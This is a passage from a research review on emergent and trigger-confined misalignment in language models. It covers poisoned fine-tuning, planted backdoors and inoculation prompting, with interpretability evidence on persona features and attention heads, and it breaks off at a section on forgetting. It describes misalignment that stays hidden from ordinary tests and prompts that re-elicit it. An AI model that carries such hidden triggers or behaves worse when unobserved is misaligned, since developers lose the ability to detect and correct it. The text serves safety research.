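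In Qwen3-235B, the early-stopped version gave 43% to 48% misaligned answers across three hostile prompts. The fully trained version gave 52% to 53%, and the secure copy gave only 21% to 27%. Most of the misalignment was therefore already present in the early-stopped version, which had passed as safe, but it appeared only under hostile prompts.

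## When emergent misalignment is confined to a context

The early-stopped Qwen3-235B passed an ordinary test of alignment, and only hostile prompts revealed what it had learned. Dubiński and colleagues found that innocent prompts can also reveal hidden misalignment if they resemble the harmful training data.

The poisoned-recipe experiment used both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, with poisoned fish dishes making up 10%, 20% or 30% of the training recipes. A judge removed any answer that was itself a recipe, so a poisoned dish couldn't count as misalignment. The GPT-4o model trained on 20% poisoned recipes gave misaligned answers to sea-related questions but not to the matched generic ones. It also did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, although emergent misalignment usually makes a model less truthful. A developer who ran only the generic questions and TruthfulQA would have missed the misalignment.

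GPT-4.1's misalignment was less confined to the condition than GPT-4o's. It gave more misaligned answers than GPT-4o to the sea-related questions, but it also gave some to generic questions, even when only 10% of the recipes were poisoned. The paper's main text reports no misaligned answers to generic questions at any share of poisoned recipes, but its question-by-question results for GPT-4.1 contradict this. GPT-4.1 could simply be more prone to misaligned answers in general, since it gave more of them to both kinds of question.

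### Insecure code mixed with ordinary conversation

The safe and poisoned recipes had the same form. To test whether the effect depends on this similarity, Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, which differ from the code in both format and subject. They trained at least three copies of each model for each proportion of insecure code. The cue was the system prompt that asks for the answer inside a Python string.

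| Model | Insecure code in the data | Misaligned with the coding prompt | Misaligned without it, at any share up to 90% | Minimum d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | 22.3% | below 0.4% | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 25.0% | below 0.4% | 2.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 31.2% | below 2.1% | 1.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 43.3% | below 2.1% | 1.9 |

The d′ values are lower bounds because they use the highest no-cue rate across all shares, and the rate at a particular share may be lower.

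Diluting the insecure code had surprisingly little effect on the cued answers. For GPT-4o, cutting its share of the training data from 90% to 20% lowered the rate of misaligned answers to cued prompts by less than three percentage points, and some misalignment remained even at 5%. But a small amount of ordinary conversation in the data removed nearly all the misalignment on prompts without the cue. Dubiński and colleagues cite the original study of emergent misalignment, in which GPT-4o trained only on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on ordinary prompts and 65% of the time on prompts that resembled coding tasks, a d′ of about 1.2. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different cues, but it suggests that making ordinary conversation 10% of the data can make a model confine misalignment to the cue much more precisely, with no change in its size.

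The condition was also broader than the exact system prompt. Misalignment rose when the researchers embedded a question in a web application template, formatted it as a Python variable to fill in, or added a note that the user was a professional Python programmer. The templates generally raised it more than the note did. Whether these cases count as hits or near-trigger leaks depends on the intended trigger, as with Saxena's paraphrases.

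DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern with insecure code and with bad computer security advice. In the advice experiment, the cue was a request to explain the answer to a complete beginner. This cue is worrying because many harmless prompts contain it, and a tester who didn't know the training data would have no reason to suspect it.

### Benign training after harmful training

Developers can also quickly reduce a model's misalignment by training it on good data afterwards. Wang and colleagues trained a GPT-4o model on secure code after insecure code had made it misaligned. After 35 updates, which used about 120 examples, its misalignment score was 0.1%, due to a single ambiguous answer. The same number of updates on good health advice brought the score down to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, every kind of misbehavior declined, but some were still above their original level after 180 updates.

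Dubiński and colleagues trained their misaligned models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful conversation. After all 10,000, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but with the coding prompt it gave them 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often. Each rate comes from about 2,400 answers, so the comparison is between roughly ten misaligned answers and one. In the model they examined most closely, the misaligned answers given with the coding prompt came from only two of the eight questions. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers, so some misalignment probably remained after the training, but the tenfold ratio is very imprecise.

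The two results are compatible, partly because they measure different things. Wang and colleagues asked general questions without any cue from the insecure code, and Dubiński and colleagues also found near-perfect recovery on such questions. The benign data differed too. Secure code is a good answer to the kind of request that had led to insecure code, so training on it directly changes what the model does in that context. Ordinary conversation contains no coding tasks, so training on it does little to directly change the model's behavior there. In line with this, Wang and colleagues found that the model retrained on secure code was less likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on health advice. Retraining on secure code might therefore have removed the cued misalignment as well, but neither group tested this.

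Benign training afterwards also reduced misalignment much more than mixing in benign data from the start. The harmful dataset has 6,000 examples, so insecure code made up more than a third of GPT-4o's training examples across the two stages. Its cued rate still ended at 0.41%, compared with 22.3% for a mixture in which only a fifth of the data was insecure code. The mixture left misalignment that can fairly be called "hidden", whereas sequential training seems to have removed most of the misalignment, at least judging by this cue.

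Models other than GPT-4o also recover quickly. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) tested three open models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, combining 12 kinds of harmful training with 12 kinds of benign training afterwards. Misalignment was low after most kinds of benign training, whether or not they were related to the harmful data. However, the speed of recovery can be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to erase misalignment almost immediately, but this was largely due to a difference in answer length. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could misalign and realign the same models repeatedly.

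Dubiński and colleagues describe a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which more misalignment remained, in a more realistic setting. Models learned to cheat on their tasks through reinforcement learning and became more broadly misaligned. Safety training on chat-like prompts then eliminated misalignment in chat-like tests. In agentic tests, where a model carries out a task instead of just answering, up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained. MacDiarmid and colleagues called this context-dependent misalignment. As in the coding experiment, the misalignment survived in the kind of situation that the safety training left out.

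### Inoculation prompting

Another approach, inoculation prompting, leaves the harmful answers in the training data but adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behavior. The instruction is omitted when the model is in use. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first demonstrated this with a harmless example. They trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish." Without that prompt, the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals.

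Their explanation is that a model learns most from outputs to which it assigned low probability. The instruction already makes Spanish likely, so the Spanish answers produce little error and training does little to make Spanish the default. Nothing in the prompt makes the capitals likely, so the model learns to use them generally. To test this, they first taught a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. The name of Alice, an assistant who wrote in capitals, gave only weak protection against capitals.

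Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, found a similar effect when training favored answers that were both playful and brief. When prompts asked for brevity during training, the model kept nearly all of the playfulness and almost none of the brevity. Their theory assumes that a roughly constant proportion of a change learned under the instruction carries over to neutral prompts. Comparing that proportion across model sizes would give direct evidence on whether larger models keep contexts apart better.

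Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code and two other datasets with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The resulting models showed almost no misalignment on ordinary questions. A similar-looking prompt that described the coding task without mentioning any flaw had no such effect. The models trained with the malicious prompt still wrote insecure code without it, perhaps because the prompt explained the malice but not the coding errors. The broad misbehavior was therefore confined to a context while the narrow one was not, the reverse of what one might expect from narrow training.

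The method even worked on a planted backdoor. Tan and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code with a trigger and 6,000 of secure code without it. During training, a system prompt said that the assistant was evil only when the user's message contained an unusual token. After training, the trigger had little effect when that system prompt was absent, even though the prompt had never named the trigger. Prompts that didn't mention a trigger weakened the backdoor much less.

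### Prompts that bring the misalignment back

An inoculated model has still learned something from the harmful answers. Tan and colleagues used the system prompt "You write secure code" to bring out misalignment in models inoculated against insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues did so with prompts unrelated to code, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI." The misalignment rate in their inoculated models reached 31%, and it was especially high when the prompt encouraged the model to be politically incorrect. The original GPT-4.1 and a copy trained on secure code stayed aligned under the same prompts, so the prompts alone can't explain the misalignment.

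They also inoculated GPT-4.1 against a dataset that gives it the persona of Adolf Hitler. The dataset has 90 questions with answers that match Hitler's biography and about 3,000 harmless examples. The 90 questions all include a distinctive formatting instruction. The inoculation prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." The table shows how often the models gave their name as Hitler when the question included the formatting instruction.

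| System prompt in the test | Without inoculation | With inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | at most 1% in seven of ten training runs |
| The inoculation prompt | 0% | nearly 100% |
| "When roleplaying, be funny!" | 69% | 0% to 90%, depending on the run |

The second row is very strong evidence that inoculation created a new trigger, because the same prompt completely suppressed the persona in models without inoculation. The third row is weaker evidence because asking for humor also raised the rate in models without inoculation, so the request may bring out the persona for reasons unrelated to the inoculation prompt. Even a prompt with the opposite meaning, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", produced the persona at a substantial rate in the inoculated models.

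Changing the inoculation prompt made the boundary much sharper. In another set of models, the prompt asked for the kind of response "a well-known 20th-century person might have given" to a personal question. Without a system prompt, none of these models called itself Hitler. With the inoculation prompt, they did so 90% of the time, but removing either "well-known" or "20th-century" reduced the rate to zero. The boundary was sharper than in the Llama backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested, which a phrase similar to the trigger set off 7% of the time. Some thorough paraphrases of the inoculation prompt also worked, so the models weren't matching its exact wording. The model and the training examples were the same as before, so the wording of one instruction can greatly affect precision at a fixed size.

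The persona and the broader misalignment weren't triggered by quite the same prompts either. With this second inoculation prompt, misaligned answers to the standard questions rose from 2% without a system prompt to 13% with some system prompts. Some of these never made the model call itself Hitler, so a test for the persona alone would have missed the misalignment they caused.

In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) repeated the basic result in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. After inoculated training on reckless advice about extreme sports, misalignment was close to zero without the inoculation prompt and between 28.9% and 40.4% with it. A neutral prompt that only named the subject produced a comparable gap. This seems to show that a fixed prompt can become a trigger without describing anything bad, as Saxena's formatting instruction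 did, although Gautam, Shah and colleagues take it as confirmation that the description of the bad behavior is what matters.

To fix this, they trained each inoculated model to answer with the inoculation prompt as it already answered without it. Up to 200 such examples reduced the cued misalignment by 96% to 100%, while the same number of ordinary instructions without the prompt reduced it only partly. This supports the idea that benign training works best when it includes the context in which the model misbehaves, which was the explanation for the difference between secure code and ordinary conversation. The training also worked for other wordings of the prompt. For the sports data, misalignment was at most 3% under every paraphrase and indirect version they tried, though for the other datasets, prompts that openly asked for malice could still have some effect.

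### The model's own answers and reasoning traces

Anthropic already uses inoculation prompting. According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues didn't include the inoculation prompt in their tests, so the results don't show whether it had become a trigger. Unlike in most of the experiments above, their models learned from their own outputs (on-policy training) and wrote out their reasoning before answering, and either difference might matter.

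To study these differences, Dubiński and colleagues trained models to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions under a system prompt that asked for them. The answers came from either the model itself or another model. A model learns almost nothing from its own unselected answers, so the researchers filtered them by an arbitrary rule, such as discarding any answer with a word that starts with "a". The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers to the standard questions when the inoculation prompt was present.

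| Model | Filter | Another model's answers | Its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | no word starting with "a" | 21.6 | 11.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | no word starting with "s", at most 8 words | 18.4 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | no word starting with "s", at most 8 words | 16.1 | 15.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | no word starting with "a" | 12.1 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | no "was", at least 12 words | 11.5 | 2.3 |

With the same filter, a model's own answers helped DeepSeek-V3.1 a great deal and Qwen3-32B hardly at all. DeepSeek-V3.1 is about 20 times larger, but the difference may not be due to size, because the last row shows that Qwen3-32B can also benefit a great deal with a different filter. That filter accepted 45% of Qwen3-32B's answers, while the rule against words starting with "a" accepted only 22%. A rule that discards most of a model's answers leaves a selection that is less typical of the model,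 so two sets of a model's own answers can differ considerably in how typical they are of it.

A finer comparison supports this explanation. Dubiński and colleagues collected wrong answers from five models and ranked them by how improbable each was under the model to be trained. The cued misalignment rate was 0.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 2.7% for Qwen3-32B after training on the most probable answers, compared with 8.7% and 15.8% after training on the fourth of five ranks. This fits the idea that models learn most from what they don't expect, but it also means that the lower rates may come from learning less overall, so they don't show a sharper boundary.

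Training on reasoning traces, the written steps before an answer, also reduced misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1. When the training data included another model's reasoning, misalignment under the inoculation prompt was 3.1%, compared with 6.3% when the researchers removed the reasoning and kept the answers. They also compare these figures with the 18.4% in the table, but the earlier experiment limited answers to 8 words and this one required at least 20, so the whole difference can't be attributed to reasoning. In Qwen3-32B, the rate with reasoning was 17.0%, about the same as in the earlier experiment without it.

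### GPT-4.1 compared with GPT-4o

GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o differed most strikingly when trained on a dataset in which users ask for insecure code for teaching purposes. The original study of emergent misalignment found that this data did not cause broad misalignment, presumably because a good reason for the request makes the answer innocent. Dubiński and colleagues put the standard questions inside a few sentences about preparing materials for a class. GPT-4.1 then gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time and GPT-4o 0.3%. Without those sentences, GPT-4.1's rate was close to zero. Copies trained on secure code had rates close to zero with or without them.

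Tan and colleagues suggest that the educational request acts as an inoculation prompt, and they also brought out misalignment by mentioning a cybersecurity class. The effect also depends on which model wrote the code. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1, code written by Claude led to 8.0% misaligned answers under the educational cue, while code written by GPT-4.1 led to none.

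Comparing GPT-4.1 with GPT-4o can't establish whether larger models learn more precise conditions, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed either model's size and the two differ in other ways too. The educational data also can't show which model separates the two contexts more precisely, because GPT-4o hardly misbehaved with or without the cue. It may have distinguished the contexts well but learned less malice from the data.

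The mixtures of insecure code and conversation are more useful because both models misbehaved there. GPT-4.1 misbehaved more often with the coding prompt, but the upper limit on its rate without the prompt was also higher, at 2.1% compared with 0.4%. A greater tendency to misbehave would raise both rates. At the 20% share, GPT-4.1's rate without the prompt would have to be below about 0.9% to match GPT-4o's minimum d′ of 1.9. The published limit allows values above and below 0.9%, and GPT-4o's true d′ may be higher than its minimum. The poisoned recipe results aren't evidence that GPT-4.1 is more precise either, since it leaked more on generic questions.

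Among the models with known sizes, even a small one showed misalignment that depended on a cue. Dubiński and colleagues cite an experiment by Joseph Bejjani on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, trained on risky financial advice. The better an inoculation prompt prevented misalignment in ordinary use, the more strongly it triggered misalignment when it appeared again in the test, and the correlation was nearly perfect. DeepSeek-V3.1 is twenty times the size of Qwen3-32B, but when each was trained on the other's wrong answers, their rates of misalignment with the cue were similar, at 18.4% for DeepSeek and 16.1% for Qwen.

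## Whether triggered and general misbehavior share internal features

A model that turns malicious only when a question involves fishing can answer those questions just as a model that is malicious everywhere does. The answers alone don't show whether the two models rely on the same internal features. If the features are shared, the models differ only in what activates them, and a larger model that keeps more closely to its trigger must be better at detecting when to activate them. If the features are different, training has created new ones for the triggered behavior, and findings about general misalignment may not apply to it.

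### A gate or a separate pathway

At each layer, a language model represents the text it has read as a long list of numbers, its activation vector. Let h be this vector for an input x before fine-tuning, and let v be a persona feature, scaled to length 1, that the model already associates with malicious characters. On the shared-direction hypothesis, fine-tuning changes the vector to

h′ = h + g(x)v

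where g(x) is a number that acts as a gate. It is near zero without the trigger and large with it. In ordinary emergent misalignment, g(x) would be large for nearly every input.

Under the separate-pathway hypothesis, training builds a mechanism used only for the trigger. The change is then g(x)w, where w points in a direction unrelated to v, and later layers turn w into the trained behavior without involving the general persona.

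The hypotheses predict different projections of the activation vector onto v, meaning how far the vector extends in that direction. If the direction is shared, the projection rises by g(x). If the pathway is separate, it rises by g(x) times the overlap between v and w, which is close to zero. The hypotheses also predict different results when researchers intervene in the model.

| Test | Shared direction | Separate pathway |
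|---|---|---|
| Probing: measure the projection onto v | Rises when the trigger is present | Stays flat even when the model misbehaves |
| Steering: add v without the trigger | Reproduces the triggered misbehavior | Produces general malice, but not the triggered behavior in particular |
| Removal: delete v with the trigger present | Stops the triggered misbehavior | Leaves the trigger working |

Probing shows only an association. Steering shows that a direction can produce a behavior, but not that the trigger works through that direction. Removing the direction is the strongest of the three tests, if doing so doesn't damage the model in other ways.

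### The toxic persona feature

Most of the causal evidence concerns models without a planted trigger. Wang and colleagues searched GPT-4o for persona features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that approximates an activation vector as a sum of directions from a very large dictionary:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant, each dᵢ is a direction and aᵢ is its strength. Training forces nearly all the strengths to zero on any one input. Researchers can then read the texts on which a feature is most active and work out what it represents. The dictionary for GPT-4o's middle layer had 2.1 million features.

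Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's activations on 44 questions before and after harmful fine-tuning. They took the 1,000 features whose strength had risen most and steered the model with each one by adding a multiple of its direction as the model answered. Ten features stood out because adding any of them made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting them made the misaligned copies behave better.

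The strongest feature was the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats it is active on jailbreak prompts that ask the model to play a role. Steering the original GPT-4o with this feature produced answers like those of a comically evil character. The change in this feature alone separated all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones in the comparison.

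Different features produced different kinds of misbehavior. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while a sarcasm feature did lead to factual errors. The v in the gating equation may therefore stand for several directions, and a trigger could switch on only some of them. That would fit the inoculated models of Dubiński and colleagues, in which some prompts brought out misaligned answers but never the Hitler persona.

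The toxic persona feature can also become more active before any misbehavior is visible. When only 5% of the training examples were harmful, the feature was clearly more active, but the misalignment score was still zero. The same happened in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. If triggered misalignment also uses this feature, a gate could be partly open on ordinary inputs without changing the answers, and a behavioral test would find no leaks. The size of g(x) would then be a finer measure of precision than the leak rate.

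Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. In all four, harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and manipulation, and weakened features for refusal and for the assistant's own identity. Steering with about a fifth of the features they selected could make an aligned model misaligned. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with a single feature produced 62% misaligned answers, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. As a control, they steered three of the models with randomly chosen features from the same lists, which almost never caused misalignment.

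However, the features that best induced misalignment weren't always the ones that best suppressed it. In Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, subtracting the strongest inducing feature did not realign the misaligned models across subjects. A direction can therefore produce malice in a model even if the fine-tuned model's misalignment doesn't depend on it. The same could be true of a triggered model, so steering alone can't show which hypothesis is correct.

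### Removing the persona during training

Nadaf tested whether misalignment can form without the persona. To find the persona in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Nadaf had the model read the same response after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. Since the response was identical, the difference in activations reflected the described speaker. Nadaf repeated this for four subjects, including computer code, and found that the resulting directions overlapped far more than expected by chance. Together they form a persona subspace, a small set of directions that replaces the single direction v.

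For a single direction of length 1, removal replaces h with

h − (v · h)v

which sets the projection onto v to zero. Nadaf did the equivalent for the whole subspace at every step of a harmful fine-tuning run. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions left them at 27.5%. The persona subspace partly overlaps the direction for the model's normal assistant role, so the result could have come from damage to that role. But the rate was still zero when Nadaf left the assistant direction intact.

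The intervention also eliminated the narrow behavior the training was meant to teach, and the score for giving the trained kind of bad advice fell from 0.902 to 0.000. One explanation is that reckless advice on one subject is itself part of the reckless persona, so a model that can't represent the persona can't learn to give the advice. The drop is also partly due to the measure, because Nadaf used the same alignment scores to measure the narrow behavior and the broad misalignment, and anything that makes all answers well aligned pushes both to zero. Either way, the experiment doesn't show how to teach a narrow harmful behavior without it spreading.

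Nadaf also injected the persona, at increasing strengths, into the original model, which had no harmful training. The share of misaligned answers rose from zero to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and finally 45.4%, while at least 98% of answers stayed coherent. A random vector of the same size had no effect. Nadaf had fixed the subspace before looking at any misaligned model, so this structure existed before the harmful training. It may come from pretraining or from the later training that made the model an assistant.

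Removal was much less effective once a model was misaligned. Deleting the subspace while a fine-tuned model answered cut its misalignment by only 36%, with a 95% confidence interval from 17% to 52%. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found a somewhat larger reduction in Qwen2.5, from 21% to 10%, when they removed a model's own persona direction. Because much of the general misalignment remained in both studies, a trigger that still works after v is removed would be weak evidence for a separate pathway, unless the triggered misbehavior survives removal better than general misalignment does.

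How researchers suppress the direction also matters. Drake and Eberstadt steered models away from the persona during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, which made them more misaligned, while steering with random directions didn't. Their explanation, as Nadaf describes it, is that steering away pushes the projection below zero, which training then compensates for. Removing the direction only sets the projection to zero. Drake and Eberstadt also found that training doesn't always activate the persona. On insecure code, a 32-billion-parameter model gave 3.4% misaligned answers after training with a LoRA adapter and 0.3% after full fine-tuning on the same data.

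### Attention heads that misaligned models share

Even if misaligned models share a direction, they could produce it through different components. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) compared the attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones, of three misaligned models. The models were copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports.

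For each copy, they computed a misalignment direction from pairs of good and bad answers. They then moved the output of one head at a time from the misaligned copy into the original model and measured how far this shifted the original along that direction. Of the 368 heads tested, three were among the five with the largest effects in all three copies.

To test whether these heads affect behavior, the researchers replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers.

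| Training subject | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Five random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Finance | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. When Haseeb and Tahir moved the heads' outputs from one misaligned copy to another, those outputs restored 59% to 119% of the effect that the second copy's own heads had on its preference for bad answers.

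This is good evidence that harmful training on different subjects uses some of the same internal components, at least in this model. It is less clear how general the result is, because the tests of behavior used nine questions and all three training runs used the same random seed, which may have made them more likely to use the same heads. None of the copies had a trigger. Replacing these heads in a model that misbehaves only when triggered would test the two hypotheses directly, because the shared-direction hypothesis predicts that the replacement would weaken the trigger.

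### Projections that rise with the trigger

In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on 500 examples in which a trigger was present and the assistant answered as an evil character, and 500 examples with the same questions, no trigger and good answers. Other versions used a flattering character or one that made things up. Both models took on the trained character when the trigger was present and stayed close to normal otherwise.

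They then measured the Qwen model's activations along an "evil" direction. The projection stayed near its usual level without the trigger but rose sharply with it, and answers with larger projections were more evil. In the triggered model, projections were also high for harmful requests that successfully jailbroke the model with the trigger, but not for requests that failed without it.

The shared-direction hypothesis predicts this result, but Su and colleagues describe the evidence as correlational. They didn't remove the direction to see whether the trigger stopped working. They also averaged the activations over the model's response, which is a problem because a model writing an evil answer also processes the evil words it has already written. Those words could raise the projection even if the trigger worked through a separate pathway. Measuring the projection at the end of the prompt,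 before the first word of the answer, would avoid this problem.

The choice of trigger and training data also makes the result less surprising. One trigger was the phrase "persona: evil", which would probably activate an evil direction even in a model with no fine-tuning. Su and colleagues also mention "SUDO" and other rare words, which are a fairer test. The model was also trained directly to play an evil character, whereas in the poisoned-recipe experiment the training data contained only recipes, and the model became more broadly malicious without being trained to. A trigger might activate the persona in the first case but not in the second.

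Nadaf came a little closer to a causal test by editing the weights of a model that had become misaligned, to stop them from writing into the persona subspace. With a trigger prompt similar to an inoculation prompt, the edited model's preference for misaligned answers rose above the threshold that Nadaf used to detect a return of misalignment. The trigger could have used the same direction as before, because the edit hadn't really removed the persona. When Nadaf extracted the persona again from the edited model, about 97% of it lay inside the subspace that the edit was supposed to have cleared. The result therefore doesn't show that the trigger bypasses the subspace.

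### How a model assembles a trigger

Language-switching backdoors are easier to study than malice because French and German are easy to measure and all models of this kind have ordinary components for them. The equivalent of v is whatever the model normally uses to write French. The developers of the Gaperon models planted a three-word Latin trigger for each language during pretraining, and two studies traced the path from trigger to output.

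Both rely on activation patching. The researchers run the model once with the trigger and store its activations. They run it again with the trigger spoiled, and then a third time with one stored activation put back. If D is the model's average score for a set of French words minus its average score for a set of English words, the importance of the restored component is

recovery = (D patched − D spoiled) / (D triggered − D spoiled)

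A recovery of 100% means that restoring this component alone brings back the full switch to French.

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. In roughly layers 3 to 7, many attention heads move information from the trigger's three words, which the tokenizer splits into nine tokens, to the last position of the prompt. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then stays at that position until the final layer, where one feed-forward block (a component that transforms each position separately) provides 62% of the recovery. Disrupting the last position at any layer stops the switch, though it can also make the output incoherent.

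As a control, they shuffled the nine tokens across the word boundaries. The model then preferred French for only 12% of prompts, compared with 98% for the intact trigger, and the heads in the early layers had almost no effect. So the heads respond to the assembled words, not just to the right tokens.

Rearranging whole words usually had little effect, unlike shuffling tokens. The correct phrase worked 98.9% of the time, and four of the five other word orders worked 96% to 97% of the time. Only the complete reversal was clearly weaker, at 69.8%. The model seems to assemble each word precisely and then combine the three in a way that depends little on their order. If the intended trigger is the exact phrase, those four orders are near-trigger leaks, with a d′ of only about 0.5, compared with about 3.2 for the shuffled tokens. The assembly step in the early layers determines how sharply the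 model distinguishes the trigger from both kinds of variant.

Kulumba and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to tell ordinary French from English. At many of the middle and later layers, the probes classified the triggered text as English, even though disrupting the trigger signal there prevented the switch to French. The last layer's probe classified the text as French again. They conclude that the signal travels in a direction perpendicular to the one for ordinary French. That conclusion is less certain than the probes' failure, because in many of these layers they found no stable direction for ordinary French to compare with the signal's.

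Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, tested how much the triggers act through the heads that normally control output language. They found the ten heads most responsive to each trigger by comparing it with ten fake Latin phrases of the same length, and the ten most important for normal language control by comparing English passages with translations. Across the models and languages, the two sets shared three to six heads, whereas chance would give almost none.

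For each language, the most important shared head also produced outputs that pointed in similar directions for triggers and ordinary text, with cosine similarities of 0.37 to 0.80 (1 means the same direction). The exception was French in the smallest model, at 0.13.

Overlap doesn't prove that a trigger depends on these heads. When Lasnier and colleagues disabled the shared heads, the model became worse at continuing in German, both after the trigger and in ordinary German text. For French, disabling the heads had no significant effect in the 8B and 24B models. The researchers attribute this to the large amount of French in the training data, which may have given the models several ways to produce French.

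### Separate detection with shared expression

Neither hypothesis fits the language-switching results at every layer. Early heads assemble the trigger, in the middle layers the signal takes a form that ordinary language probes miss, and the output stage relies partly on components that the model already uses for the language. The change therefore looks like g(x)w, a separate pathway, in the middle of the network and more like g(x)v, a shared one, near the end, so a researcher's conclusion would depend on which layers they probed.

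For malicious behavior, the evidence moderately favors a shared direction. Removal and injection experiments show that a persona can control general misalignment, misaligned models with different training reach that persona through some of the same attention heads, and a trigger increases the projection onto an "evil" direction. It would also be simpler for training to reuse a persona that the model already has. Inoculated models are also consistent with a shared direction, since a single system prompt can bring out many kinds of misbehavior that were not trained separately.

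Soligo and colleagues, however, found distinct internal directions for broad misalignment and for misalignment limited to the trained task. Dubiński and colleagues cite this as support for the view that the conditional and unconditional parts of a model's misalignment are separable, which could explain why a treatment removes one and leaves the other. But a narrow task is not quite the same as a trigger. A conditionally misaligned model has many bad behaviors, so it could need the broad direction even if a model with a single bad behavior doesn't.

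No published study appears to have tested whether deleting the persona direction removes broad misalignment that occurs only with a trigger. A fairly simple experiment would delete the direction while the trigger is present, for example in one of Saxena's models with the formatting instruction. A full test would also make the same deletion in a generally misaligned copy, since some misalignment survives even there, and would check that the trigger's effect doesn't disappear only because the answers become incoherent.

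If the shared-direction hypothesis is right, precision depends mainly on how well the gate g(x) separates real triggers from similar inputs, and little on the persona itself. Researchers could measure this separation by projecting activations at the end of triggered, near-trigger and ordinary prompts onto v, then calculating d′ from the three distributions. They would need to choose a layer where the signal has already reached the shared direction, or the gate would appear closed for every input.

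### Model sizes in these studies

No study has compared the precision of such a gate across model sizes. The main persona studies of triggers used two models from different families, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Su and colleagues measured the behavior of both but reported internal projections only for the larger one.

Their behavioral results are also mixed. They combined the trigger with prompts that suited each character and counted how often the model gave usable help with 100 harmful requests. With the evil character, the 14B model did so 95% of the time and the 8B model 89%. With the flattering character, the 14B model did so 44% of the time and the 8B model 58%. Without the trigger, both models refused 92% to 97% of harmful requests across the three characters.

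Lasnier and colleagues offer the only comparison of triggered models within one family. At 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, the French and German triggers shared three, five and six of their ten heads. Larger models may therefore use more of the same heads for different triggers. However, the study had only one model of each size, and noisy measurements for the French trigger in the smallest model could have hidden some of its overlap. The most important shared head still produced different outputs for French and German, so the increase in overlap doesn't mean that larger models confuse the triggers. The study used fake triggers to find the heads but doesn't compare how often those fake triggers caused a switch at each size.

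Drake and Eberstadt compared two sizes of Qwen2.5 without triggers. Steering the models away from the persona during training raised misalignment from about 24% to 50% in the 7B model and from about 19% to 28% in the 32B model, with three training runs at each size. The larger model was less affected by this constraint on training, but the experiment doesn't show how well either model would confine misbehavior to a trigger.

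Gates may also be harder to find in larger models. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) studied how models go from detecting sensitive content to refusing. It compared four pairs of smaller and larger models, and in every pair the strongest effect of any single attention head was smaller in the larger model. If larger models spread a gate over more components, testing heads one at a time could miss it.

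## Whether larger models forget less when trained on new tasks

Fine-tuning teaches a model a conditional behavior by changing weights that the model also uses for other things. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities or behaviors caused by later training. Forgetting matters for precision because a narrowly learned change should leave the rest of the model's behavior intact, and because a conditional behavior the model already has must survive later training. Most research on forgetting and model size measures general abilities before and after fine-tuning.

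Forgetting differs somewhat from a leak, in which newly trained behavior appears where it shouldn't. A model can lose a fact without leaking. But if a model newly trained to write program code answers a history question with code, that is a leak, and the answer may count as forgotten history on a history test.

### Counting answers that turn from right to wrong

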